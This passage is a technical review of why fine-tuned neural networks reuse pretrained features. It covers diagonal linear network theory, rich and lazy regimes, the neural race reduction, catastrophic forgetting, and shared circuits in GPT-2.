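Lindsey and Lippl have an exact result for fine-tuning in a simpler model, the diagonal linear network. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, Σ β_d x_d, where each coefficient β_d is the product of a first-layer weight and an output weight. (A second pathway with the same structure is subtracted from the first, which lets the network start at zero and learn coefficients of either sign.) Each feature is a single input, and learning a feature means increasing its first-layer weight.

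Pretraining starts from tiny weights and grows the first-layer weight of each feature to √|β_aux|, where β_aux is the coefficient that the pretraining task required. The experimenter then resets all the output weights to a small number γ and gives both pathways the same first-layer weights, so that the output starts at zero again. Fine-tuning trains both layers on the main task.

During fine-tuning, the first-layer weight changes in proportion to the output weight and the output weight in proportion to the first-layer weight. Solving the two equations together gives

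β_main = (|β_aux| + γ²) · sinh(A),

where A is the total push that the training errors have applied to that feature. If the feature was strong after pretraining, a small push is enough. For β_main = 1 and γ² = 0.01, a feature with β_aux = 1 needs A = 0.87, and a feature that pretraining left at zero needs 5.30.

Lindsey and Lippl prove that, among all the solutions that fit the main task perfectly, gradient descent with very small steps reaches the one that minimises

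Σ (|β_aux| + γ²) · q(2β_main / (|β_aux| + γ²)), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

The formula adds up the push each coefficient requires as it grows from zero to its final value, because the slope of each term is 2·arcsinh(β_main/(|β_aux| + γ²)), which equals 2A. For the pretrained feature, z = 2/1.01 = 1.98 and q = 0.917, so the weight cost is 1.01 × 0.917, or about 0.93. For the new feature, z = 200 and q = 861.7, so the weight cost is 0.01 × 861.7, or about 8.6, which is 9.3 times as large.

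This gap is larger than in joint training. In joint training, once the auxiliary task uses a feature at strength 1, having the main task use it too adds 0.83 to the weight cost, while giving the main task its own feature adds 2, about 2.4 times as much. In linear networks, fine-tuning therefore favours old features more strongly than joint training does.

Suppose a single training example contains an old and a new feature, both with value 1, and the target is 1. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit this example. Both features receive the same push, so their coefficients end up in the ratio 1.01 to 0.01, and the old feature contributes 99% of the output.

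If we add a second example in which only the old feature is present and the target is 0, the only perfect fit has a coefficient of 0 on the old feature and 1 on the new one. Fine-tuning reaches this solution, with a penalty of 8.6. The penalty only affects which solution is chosen among those that fit the data, so it has the most influence when there are few examples. A bias towards old features is therefore compatible with Boursier and Flammarion's proof that fine-tuning learns a missing feature when the task requires it.

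### Rich, lazy and nested learning

The size of the initial weights strongly affects how much a network changes its features. With large initial weights, a small relative change is enough to fit the data, and the features barely change. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the initial weights are small, and the network has to build up the features it uses.

In a diagonal linear network trained on one task, the lazy regime minimises Σβ² and the rich regime minimises Σ|β|, where the β are the feature coefficients. Suppose a training example has a value of 1 for feature A, 0.8 for feature B, and a target of 1. The lazy solution has coefficients of 0.61 on A and 0.49 on B, while the rich solution has 1 on A and 0 on B. Rich training is therefore biased towards sparse solutions, which use few features, and it needs fewer examples than lazy training when the true rule is sparse.

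Fine-tuning combines the lazy and rich penalties. When an old feature's pretrained coefficient, β_aux, is large compared with the coefficient the new task needs, β_main, its weight cost is close to β_main²/|β_aux|. This is quadratic in β_main, as in the lazy regime, but smaller for features with larger pretrained coefficients. For a new feature, the weight cost rises almost in proportion to |β_main|, as in the rich regime. A fine-tuned network therefore tends to use many of its old features a little and add few new ones.

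Pretraining is usually broad and fine-tuning narrow, so a new task may need only five of forty old features. A network that spreads its reliance over all forty will need more examples to find the right five. Lindsey and Lippl found an intermediate regime that avoids this problem, in which the network still favours old features over new ones but also favours a small subset of the old ones. They first called this nested feature learning and later nested feature selection.

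In linear networks, they reached this regime by multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 between pretraining and fine-tuning. A factor of 0.1 divides the effective β_aux by 100, because the penalty depends on the square of the first-layer weight. The table shows this calculation for γ = 0.001, the value in their experiments. The last column uses the earlier example with A and B, but both are now old features with β_aux = 1.

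| Factor applied to pretrained weights | Cost of coefficient 1 on an old feature | Cost of coefficient 1 on a new feature | Coefficients on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 27.0 | 0.61 and 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 27.0 | 0.77 and 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 17.8 | 27.0 | 0.90 and 0.13 |

As the scaling factor falls, the network concentrates on A, but the advantage of old features over new ones shrinks from 29-fold to 1.5-fold. This trade-off is a theorem: when γ is negligible, if a 1% increase in β_main raises a feature's weight cost by p%, then a 1% increase in β_aux lowers it by (p − 1)%. In this example, p is 1.89 with unscaled weights and 1.23 at a scaling factor of 0.1. The preference for old features is strongest at p = 2, where the bias to sparsity disappears. At p = 1, the bias to sparsity is complete and pretraining has no influence.

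So a strong weight-cost bias towards reuse favours existing components over new ones, but it doesn't help select which existing components to reuse.

Lindsey and Lippl tested these predictions in teacher-student experiments, in which a network with known features (the teacher) generates the training data for another network (the student). Their linear tasks had 1,000 inputs, 40 of which mattered for each task, and 1,024 pretraining examples. They trained every network until its training error was below 10⁻¹⁰, so differences on new examples reflected which solution it had reached rather than how well it fit the training data.

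When the two tasks used the same 40 features, fine-tuning and joint training needed fewer examples than training on the main task alone. Fine-tuning did best, as expected from its larger gap in weight cost between old and new features. When the tasks had no features in common, fine-tuned networks almost matched networks trained from scratch in the rich regime and clearly beat those trained in the lazy regime, so they had learned new features about as well as networks without pretraining. When the features partly overlapped, fine-tuning beat both training from scratch and linear probing, which freezes the old features and trains only the output weights.

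When the main task needed only some of the old features, unscaled networks got little or no benefit from the smaller number of features. Networks rescaled by 0.1 or 0.01 learned such tasks from fewer examples, and still learned a task with five old features more easily than one with five new ones.

### Related features in ReLU networks

A diagonal network can only make a feature stronger or weaker, but a ReLU unit can also change what it detects by rotating its input weights to a new direction. Lindsey and Lippl could not derive what gradient descent minimises for ReLU networks. In the revised version of their paper, they instead calculated an explicit penalty, the sum of squared changes in all the weights, which is the same distance that appears in the Gaussian PAC-Bayes bound.

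Their formula puts a number on the difference between adapting a feature and forming a new one. Suppose a pretrained unit has input weights of length 1 and an output weight reset to 0, and the new task needs a feature of strength 1. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one, so that ρ = 1 means the same feature and ρ = 0 an unrelated one. If u is the new length of the input weights, the output weight must be 1/u, and the cost is

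1/u² + u² + 1 − 2uρ,

at whichever u makes it smallest. The same feature costs 0.67. A feature at ρ = 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, costs 0.94. Turning the unit into a detector of something unrelated costs 3, while building the feature on an idle unit, with weights near zero, costs 2. The break-even point is ρ ≈ 0.47, or about 62 degrees. If the old and new features are closer than that, it takes less weight change to adapt the old unit than to use an idle one.

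If features are compared by how much the weights must change, a network should often reuse an old feature by adapting it. Adapting a closely related feature would take less change than forming a new one from an idle unit, even if many units were idle. A large supply of idle units would, however, protect unrelated features, because overwriting one takes more change than using an idle unit.

The experiments with ReLU networks gave partly similar results. The students had 1,000 hidden units and the teachers usually had six. Fine-tuned students again benefited from shared features and could still learn new ones. But when the two tasks used exactly the same features, joint training outperformed fine-tuning, the reverse of the linear result. Lindsey and Lippl suggest that fine-tuned units drift away from the correct directions when there are too few examples to constrain them. A rotation to ρ =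 0.99 raises the cost in the formula only from 0.67 to 0.70, so the penalty does little to prevent small drifts.

When each main-task feature had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a pretraining feature, fine-tuning performed better than joint training. When some main-task features were identical to pretraining features and others were only related, joint training was better with few main-task examples and fine-tuning was better with more. These networks are biased toward features *similar* to the old ones, which can hurt performance when the old features were already right.

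The ReLU networks also showed nested feature selection without any rescaling. Lindsey and Lippl fine-tuned a network on a task that needed one old feature, grouped its hidden units by direction, and found that it had in effect concentrated on a single feature. Multiplying the pretrained weights by 10 before fine-tuning removed this selectivity, and multiplying them by 0.1 removed most of the advantage of old features over new ones. The scale at which a network becomes selective therefore depends on its architecture and the tasks, so the linear formula can't predict it for a large model.

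### Image networks

To test the idea on real data, Lindsey and Lippl trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of small photographs. The auxiliary task was to distinguish 98 of the classes, and the main task was to distinguish the remaining two. As with the ReLU networks, joint training worked better than fine-tuning when there were few main-task examples, and worse when there were more.

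Rescaling the weights by a factor below 1 before fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially, and smaller factors helped more, until the networks became difficult to train. Lindsey and Lippl also pretrained ResNet-18 and VGG11, an older image network, on ImageNet. They fine-tuned both networks on the image collection CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 also on a second collection, STL-10. They used a factor of 0.5 throughout, without searching for the best one, and rescaling helped in every case, by varying amounts.

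Better accuracy alone does not establish that the networks were selecting old features. Small weights could help for other reasons, so Lindsey and Lippl looked at the activations too. They counted the effective number of dimensions in a layer with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ's are the variances of the activations along their principal directions. Five directions with equal variance give 5, and one dominant direction gives a value close to 1. A related measure counts the dimensions that two sets of activations share. If fine-tuning selects a subset of the old features, the number of dimensions should fall, and almost all those that remain should also be present in the pretrained network.

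Both things happened in the rescaled ResNets, but the number of dimensions did not fall in the ResNets fine-tuned without rescaling. This is good evidence that rescaling makes a deep network more selective, and suggests that ordinary fine-tuning of this network is not selective at all. Neither measure involves intervening on a feature, so they can't establish that the network uses the inherited dimensions to perform the new task.

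Lindsey and Lippl found no benefit from rescaling in Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It is hard to say what this means for reuse, because a network that already selects features at its normal scale, as the small ReLU networks did, would also gain nothing from smaller weights. But language models, which matter most for the general claim, are transformers too, so the theory's most practical prediction has its weakest support in that type of network.

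### When pretraining stops mattering

The penalty for fine-tuning assumes that pretraining began from tiny weights, equal in both layers. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, removed this assumption for diagonal linear networks. Apart from a constant factor, the formula stays the same, but the quantity |β_aux| + γ² becomes

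s = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_aux/c)²)) + γ².

Here c measures the overall size of the initial weights. λ ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the first layer starts with smaller weights than the second. If c is tiny and λ is 0, s reduces to |β_aux| + γ².

These settings can nearly remove the advantage of old features. In the following examples, β_aux = 1 and γ = 0. With c = 0.001 and λ = 0, a coefficient of 1 has a weight cost of 0.93 on an old feature and 11.8 on a new one. Changing λ to −0.99 raises these costs to 8.6 and 21.0, which reduces the ratio between them from 12.7 to 2.4. With c = 10 and λ = 0, the costs are almost equal, at 0.0499 and 0.0500, because the initial weights were so large that pretraining barely changed them and the network has hardly any learned features to reuse. A large γ has the same effect.

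Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether fine-tuning depends on pretraining and whether it favours sparse solutions. They predicted the error on new examples in each regime using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Simulations matched the predictions.

| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Few features, old or new | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
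| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Old features, many at once | c near 0, λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many features, old or new | Very large c or γ |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few of the old features | Intermediate settings |

The intermediate regime corresponds to nested feature selection. In the cases compared, it gave the lowest error when the new task used a subset of the old features. The lazy regime that depends on pretraining was best when the new task used all of them, and the rich regime with little dependence on pretraining was best when it used none. A weaker form of the trade-off also holds, because no setting has both biases at full strength, though some lose both.

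The quality of pretraining also matters. With too few pretraining examples to determine the right coefficients, the balance between layers made little difference, because the network had learned little worth reusing. With more examples, though still not enough, a smaller first layer could help even when the tasks shared all their features, because it left the network freer to correct small errors from pretraining.

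Anguita and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment in deep networks with fifty random choices of the two held-out classes. Scaling down the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and scaling up the whole network reduced it. The individual scales did not always rank in the same order, but those differences were not statistically significant. The benefit of scaling down the early layers persisted with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers instead.

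Anguita and colleagues also pretrained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Pretraining used the moduli 33, 145 and 194. Fine-tuning used the same moduli, three new ones built from the same prime factors (55, 87 and 97), and three with unfamiliar factors (49, 127 and 169). The last group was noticeably harder, as expected if the networks reuse features tied to the prime factors, though the researchers did not remove any features to check. Reducing the scale of the first layer generally helped here too, so the lack of benefit in Vision Transformers does not extend to all transformers.

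*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses a different idealisation, in which network layers are infinitely wide. It gives each training phase its own richness setting, so a network can learn features freely in pretraining and then either keep them fixed or change them again on the second task. In a Bayesian version of the theory, an elastic coupling between the old and new weights controls how much the network reuses. In both theories, the extent of reuse therefore depends on the training setup, and gradient descent favours old features in only part of the range of settings.

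The exact theory's assumptions differ from how language models are trained. Its networks are trained with squared error and infinitely small steps until they fit their data perfectly. Language models are often fine-tuned for only a few passes through the data, stopping well before a perfect fit. They also usually keep their output layer, whereas the theory resets it and balances the two pathways. Anguita and colleagues note that without this balancing, the network would also be biased towards using each old feature with the same sign as before. A model that keeps its output layer may therefore be more conservative than the formula suggests.

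A more basic limitation is that a diagonal linear network has no circuits. Its features are single inputs, and it cannot connect one learned feature to another. The theory explains why a network would keep using a feature such as the sum direction of an adder, and the ReLU calculation explains why it might adapt a nearby one. Neither covers recombination, where the comparison would also have to include the weight needed to connect old components.

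Nobody has yet measured these biases in a large model. In a talk on the four regimes, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Dominé (2026) lists as open questions whether researchers can measure sparsity bias and dependence on pretraining in large networks, and whether one still falls as the other rises.

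## Why existing and shared pathways learn faster

Two solutions can have the same weight penalty, yet one can take much longer to learn than the other. The timing matters because all parts of a network learn from the same error. Once one pathway (a chain of weights from input to output) has reduced the error, little error remains to train the others, even if they would have solved the task equally well.

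### Two paths to one target

The smallest example is a path with an input weight a and an output weight b. Its output is ab, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

The gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, so a path learns slowly when both are small.

Suppose pretraining has built a feature with a = 1, which the new task does not use yet, so b = 0. A fresh feature starts with a = b = 0.01. At the first step, the existing feature's output weight grows at a rate of 1, and both of the fresh feature's weights grow at a rate of 0.01.

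To find how long each path takes, note that a·da/dt equals b·db/dt, so the difference c = a² − b² never changes. The output p = ab then follows

dp/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − p) = √(c² + 4p²) · (1 − p).

For the existing feature, c = 1. As p rises to half the target, the square root rises only from 1 to 1.41, so the time is between ln 2/1.41 = 0.49 and ln 2 = 0.69. Numerical integration gives 0.60. For the fresh feature, c = 0 and the equation becomes dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), which has an S-shaped solution. It reaches half the target after ½ ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 4.6 time units, and spends half of that time below 1% of the target.

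Now let both paths feed the same output, so the error is 1 minus the sum of their products. Let E be the error added up over training time. In each path, a + b grows by a factor of e^E and a − b shrinks by the same factor. The existing path therefore outputs (e^{2E} − e^{−2E})/4 and the fresh path outputs 0.0001·e^{2E}. Training stops when the outputs sum to 1, at e^{2E} ≈ 4.234, or E ≈ 0.72. The existing path then outputs (4.234 − 0.236)/4 ≈ 0.9996, and the fresh path outputs about 0.0004.

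| | Existing feature | Fresh feature |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | a = 1, b = 0 | a = b = 0.01 |
| Initial growth rate of ab | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Time to half the target, trained alone | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Final output, trained side by side | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

The fresh path would have reached the target exactly on its own. This requires an accumulated error of 4.6, but only 0.72 accumulates when the existing path is also present.

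This effect depends on how small the fresh weights are. If an idle unit already detects the useful feature with a = 0.5 and b = 0, it eventually supplies 20% of the output, because two such paths share the target in proportion to the squares of their input weights. Pretrained networks contain many units with sizeable weights, so the example with 0.01 probably exaggerates an old feature's advantage over the strongest alternative.

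### When the old feature fits only partly

An old feature can remove only the error it can explain. Suppose the target equals the new feature, and the old feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it. The old path quickly fits 81% of the target's variance. This reduces the training signal on the fresh path to 19% of its original strength, so that path takes about 23 time units to reach half the target instead of 4.6. After ten units, it still supplies only about 1.5% of the target. With enough training, the fresh path takes over completely, because only the new feature can bring the error to zero. The network would therefore still rely on the imperfect old feature after a short fine-tuning run, but not after a long one.

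In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse the same kind of competition among many features. Their network keeps its pretrained output, whereas Lindsey and Lippl reset the output to zero before fine-tuning. The results hold in the limit where μ, a measure of the imbalance between the two layers, goes to zero. In this limit, training proceeds in jumps. The network first refits the inherited features to the new data while keeping their signs. These features start at their thresholds, while every other feature stays at zero until its accumulated push reaches ½ ln(1/μ). With μ = 0.0001, this threshold is 4.6, as for the fresh path in the example.

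This order reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose a task needs s features out of d, and pretraining has supplied all but m of them, with the right signs and no irrelevant ones. Without noise, the required number of examples grows like s + m log d. The log d factor comes from searching through all d features, and it applies only to the m missing ones. With noisy data, Declèves and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, training recovers the missing features before it picks up any new irrelevant ones, so stopping early can give the right set. But if pretraining supplied irrelevant features, the network may still contain them when training stops.

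Giving layers different learning rates can reverse the advantage of old features. In the fine-tuning scheme that Boursier and Flammarion analyse, the output weights adjust almost instantly, and a hidden unit turns towards a new direction at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of its input weights. For the same slope of the loss, an unused unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as an old unit of length 1. Its small input weights help here because a large output weight compensates for them and amplifies the gradient.

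Boursier and Flammarion compared several methods on a task with 20 old features, one new one, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. When the output weights were trained much faster than the hidden layer, the old features stayed almost intact. Fine-tuning all layers at one rate distorted them and did worse on new examples, although both methods brought the training loss close to zero. So whether old pathways learn faster in the two-path example depends on training both layers at similar rates, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

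### The neural race reduction

A pathway shared by several tasks can also learn faster because they all train it at once. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyzes this effect in gated deep linear networks. Their layers only multiply and add, but gates switch parts of the network on or off for each input. This lets the network compute functions that no linear network can, such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A ReLU unit is similar but acts as its own gate, switching on when its total input is positive.

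For given gates, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all the pathways that run through it. Each term multiplies the pathway's remaining error by the weights before and after that matrix. The gradient in the two-path example uses the same multiplication but has no sum, because only one pathway runs through each weight.

The main example is a routing task with M kinds of input and M kinds of output, which makes M² possible routes. Each kind of input has its own first-layer matrix, each kind of output has its own last-layer matrix, and a hidden matrix connects them. If M = 10 and training includes all 100 routes, each first-layer matrix belongs to 10 routes. A hidden matrix belongs to all 100 if every route shares it, or to one if each route has its own.

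Saxe and colleagues reduce the whole network to a few numbers for each pattern in the data. Let B₁ be the strength with which the first and last matrices transmit a pattern, and B₂ the strength for the hidden matrix. If P routes share each hidden matrix, then

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) · B₂B₁ · [S − B₂B₁²D]

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) · B₁² · [S − B₂B₁²D].

S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs, D is its variance in the inputs, and τ sets the unit of time. The bracket is the remaining error, which reaches zero when B₂B₁² = S/D, whatever P is. Sharing therefore changes how fast the network learns, but not what it computes on trained routes. For M = 10, both prefactors are 0.01 when every route has its own hidden matrix. When all 100 routes share one, the prefactor is 0.1 for the outer matrices and 1 for the hidden matrix. For the same weights and error, the outer matrices then learn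 10 times as fast and the hidden matrix 100 times as fast.

The reduction is exact when all pathways have data with the same underlying patterns and the starting weights are aligned with those patterns. Simulations that started from small random weights followed the prediction closely.

The equations describe networks with different amounts of sharing separately. Applying them to a single network that could contain both shared and separate pathways requires the race argument, in which the most widely shared pathways learn first and remove the error that would have trained the rest. In support, Saxe and colleagues report that networks free to form separate representations followed the curve for full sharing.

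To test for sharing, researchers trained networks on each kind of input with only some kinds of output, then measured the error on the remaining routes. A network can handle an untrained route if its input matrix writes to a common code that its output matrix reads, but it would fail if its pathways were separate. For M = 10, errors on untrained routes were large when training covered only a few routes, and networks reliably generalised once it covered about 40% of them. With few routes, the shared solution doesn't learn enough faster than separate pathways to dominate.

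The effect disappears when the initial weights are large. All the networks learned the trained routes, but only those with small initial weights could handle untrained routes. Large initial weights put the network in the lazy regime, where each kind of input keeps its own random internal code.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the test with images:

- The CIFAR test combined 40 rotations of small photographs with 40 ways of shuffling the class labels, which gives 1,600 tasks.
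- The larger MNIST test combined 100 ways of scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits with 100 label shuffles, which gives 10,000 tasks.

In both tests, accuracy on untrained routes matched accuracy on trained ones once training covered about 40% of the routes. Small initial weights were again necessary. MNIST networks with a mild non-linearity reached the same point at about 25%, so the threshold varies. In the CIFAR test, a frozen, pretrained ResNet first processed the images, so the gated network did not have to learn visual features itself.

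### Sharing and head starts are different advantages

The neural race reduction describes tasks learned together from small random weights, where learning is biased towards sharing among the tasks. This bias does not depend on which component existed first. The two-path example has only one task, and its bias is towards a feature that already exists.

During fine-tuning, old tasks that are no longer in the training data contribute no gradient, so sharing weights with them gives a new task only the head start from pretraining. If fine-tuning covers many new tasks, sharing among them can favour a new component over an old one. Suppose a hundred tasks share a new input weight a = 0.01, and each has its own squared loss and its own output weight of 0.01. The input weight receives gradients from all hundred tasks, and each task reaches half its target after 0.4 time units. A task that instead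 uses an existing feature, which none of the other tasks use, takes 0.6.

The experimenters also set the gates by hand, which is the larger gap between the theory and ordinary networks. Their choice of which parts are active for each input determines which pathways can be shared. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training ReLU networks, which form their own gating, and looking for a gated linear network that learns in exactly the same way.

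One of their tasks is an exclusive-or problem with an extra input that separates the two classes by a margin of 2Δ. A gated network with two pathways can use the extra input, and one with four pathways can treat each of the four examples separately. The two-pathway network learns faster only when Δ is above about 0.82. The ReLU networks behaved like whichever gated network learned faster, so they adopted the four-pathway solution even at margins where the simpler two-pathway solution would have worked perfectly. The solution that is learned fastest is therefore not always the simplest.

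In a second task, the network must give an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties are the same in every context, and others apply in only one. After training, no hidden unit was active in only one context. One group of units was active in all three, and three other groups were each active in two. With four contexts the groups were active in three, and with five they were active in four, so reuse increased with the number of contexts. Jarvis and colleagues argue that, on this task, this arrangement learns fastest of those possible in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their proof relies on simulation to compare the last two candidate arrangements. Adding a second hidden layer left the arrangement much the same, though its timing varied between runs.

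This kind of reuse does not produce modules with one clean function each. A group that is active in two contexts also produces output for properties that do not apply in the current one, and other groups have to cancel that output. Removing one group would impair performance in several contexts at once, as the reuse hypothesis predicts.

Networks can also share a feature only partly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how far a network comes to represent one concept in the same way in two contexts. They use coloured shapes and take the direction in activation space from circles to squares, once among red shapes and once among blue ones. A cosine of 1 between the two directions means that a single shape feature serves both colours. For a linear network with two layers, after unlimited training, the cosine is

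α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio in the targets. With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, α is 0.67. If the targets contain no interaction, for instance when the network labels shape and colour separately, α is 1.

In this model, the data alone determine how much the network finally shares, provided the starting weights are above zero. A head start would therefore be temporary, though the starting scale affects the highest cosine reached during training. The theory assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current features. In a deep image network, which does not meet that assumption, Yang and colleagues found that the cosine did not rise steadily, and that it levelled off well below 1.

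### Forgetting as a cost of reuse

When a network reuses a component for a new task, training can change that component and damage performance on the old task. In the two-path example, the input weight of the existing feature grows from 1 to 1.27 by the end of training. If the old task uses the same feature through its own output weight, and that weight stays fixed, its output becomes 27% too large. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

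Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked why forgetting is often worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer will be tempted to treat everything as a nail. In their model, a network with two hidden units learns two tasks in turn, each depending on a single feature. One unit specialises in the first task and the other stays almost inactive, so the network could use the inactive unit to learn the second task without overwriting what it learned for the first.

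How far it uses that room depends on V, the overlap between the two features:

- When the features are unrelated (V = 0), the idle unit learns the second task and the old one hardly moves.
- When they are identical (V = 1), the network mostly keeps using the old unit, which does no harm.
- In between, the network changes the old unit and activates the idle one as well, and forgetting is worst.

Two opposite trends produce the peak in forgetting. As the tasks become more similar, the network reuses the old unit more, but complete reuse would do less damage. If reuse rose in proportion to V and the damage fell in proportion to 1 − V, forgetting would be proportional to V(1 − V), which is largest at V = 0.5. The real curves are more complicated, but the same reasoning applies.

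Lee and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on pictures of clothing, and varied the similarity of two tasks by blending their images and labels. They switched off each hidden unit in turn and measured how much the error rose. The first task relied mostly on one or two units, and the more similar the second task was, the more it generally relied on the same ones. Because the network's training history is known, this is direct evidence that it reuses units after the objective changes. The experiment also supports the narrower claim that the bias towards reuse is strong for similar tasks and weak for unrelated ones.

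Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the first task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the first task, Fᵢ is its Fisher value for that task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the network towards using its idle unit. At the strongest setting, λ = 10,000, the old unit was practically frozen, so the networks learned the second task in almost the same way however similar it was to the first. Penalising changes to an old component can therefore make a network more likely to form a new one. If the old unit had fitted the new task without any change, the penalty would not have discouraged the network from using it.

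Replay, another remedy, mixes examples from the first task into training on the second. It worked much better than the penalty when the tasks were unrelated or identical, but worse when they were moderately similar. In that range, Lee and colleagues found that starting again from random weights and training on both tasks gave better results on both than continuing from the weights learned on the first task.

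### Loss of plasticity

After long training on a series of tasks, a network can learn new ones more slowly or less well, even if it doesn't need to remember the old ones. This is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and others reported in 2024 that ordinary deep networks trained on long sequences of image tasks eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random weights preserved the networks' ability to learn.

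A ReLU unit can stop learning if its total input is negative on every training example. Its output is then always zero, so its output weight receives no gradient. The ReLU's slope is also zero for negative inputs, so the unit's input weights receive no gradient either. The unit still counts as spare capacity in a tally of the network's weights, but training on those examples cannot use it to form a new component.

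This makes it harder to attribute reuse to faster learning in existing components. A network with many inactive units may keep relying on old components, even when they suit the task badly, because it has few working units from which to form new ones. Resetting the inactive units before fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations. If the network then forms a new component, the earlier reuse was at least partly due to lost plasticity. If it still adapts the old one, faster learning is the more likely cause.

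## Shared and duplicated components across tasks

Theories of learning speed describe simplified networks. To study less simplified ones, researchers locate the parts of a trained network that each task uses and compare them. Some studies have found one component used for many tasks, and others have found two copies of the same function in a single network. Most of these networks learned all their tasks together, so the findings are more informative about when networks share components instead of duplicating them than about what a trained network does when given a new objective.

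### Two language tasks in GPT-2

The best-known case of sharing in a language model comes from a 2023 study of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks that look different. In indirect object identification, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, the next one begins "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should predict "Matthew". In the coloured objects task, the prompt gives one solved example, lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

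The researchers traced both circuits with path patching. They ran the model on two nearly identical prompts with different answers, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and let the change reach only selected later parts. If the answer shifted, the head belonged to the circuit. They started from the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. Both circuits turned out to have three steps:

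| Step | Indirect object identification | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs twice |
| Signal where to look | Inhibition heads steer attention away from Robert | Content gatherer heads steer attention towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy a word to the output | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

In the name task, a negative mover head also lowers the probability of "Robert".

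The two circuits, built by keeping the top 2% of heads at each step, contained 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these (78%) served both tasks. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head served only the names task, and three content gatherers served only the colours task. The circuits therefore had 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two.

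Unrelated tasks give a fairer baseline than random selection. In one, the model had to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. That circuit had 18 components, of which four (22%) were also used for the coloured objects task and three (17%) for indirect object identification. The circuit for naming a country's capital shared 25% of its components with each of those tasks. By the same measure, the overlap between coloured objects and indirect object identification is 86 to 89%. The few components shared with the capitals task included four of the seven mover heads in its circuit, so the copying step is more general than the rest.

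GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were also active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the intervention supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is more informative, because they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from their role in the name task.

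Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model does not use these heads properly without help because the information about which object the question concerns is not ready in time. The content gatherers, which collect this information, are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads, which depend on it, are at about the same depth, in layers 12 and 13. A network can therefore contain a suitable component but be unable to use it because its layer is too early.

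The researchers chose the colour task because its solution resembled the known one for names, so the 78% overlap is not typical. The overlap also fell in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the heads that GPT-2 XL used for names also copied words in the colour task, with less effect on the answer. The larger model seems to have several interchangeable copying heads and to rely on different ones for each task, which is closer to duplication than to reuse. The comparison in larger models was preliminary and covered only the last step of each circuit.

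Researchers have more recently studied whether a model uses the same components when a problem appears in a different format. Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that Llama uses the same neurons to add in both sums written in digits and questions about the calendar. The model converts the result to a month name after these neurons, so they can work with numbers in both cases.

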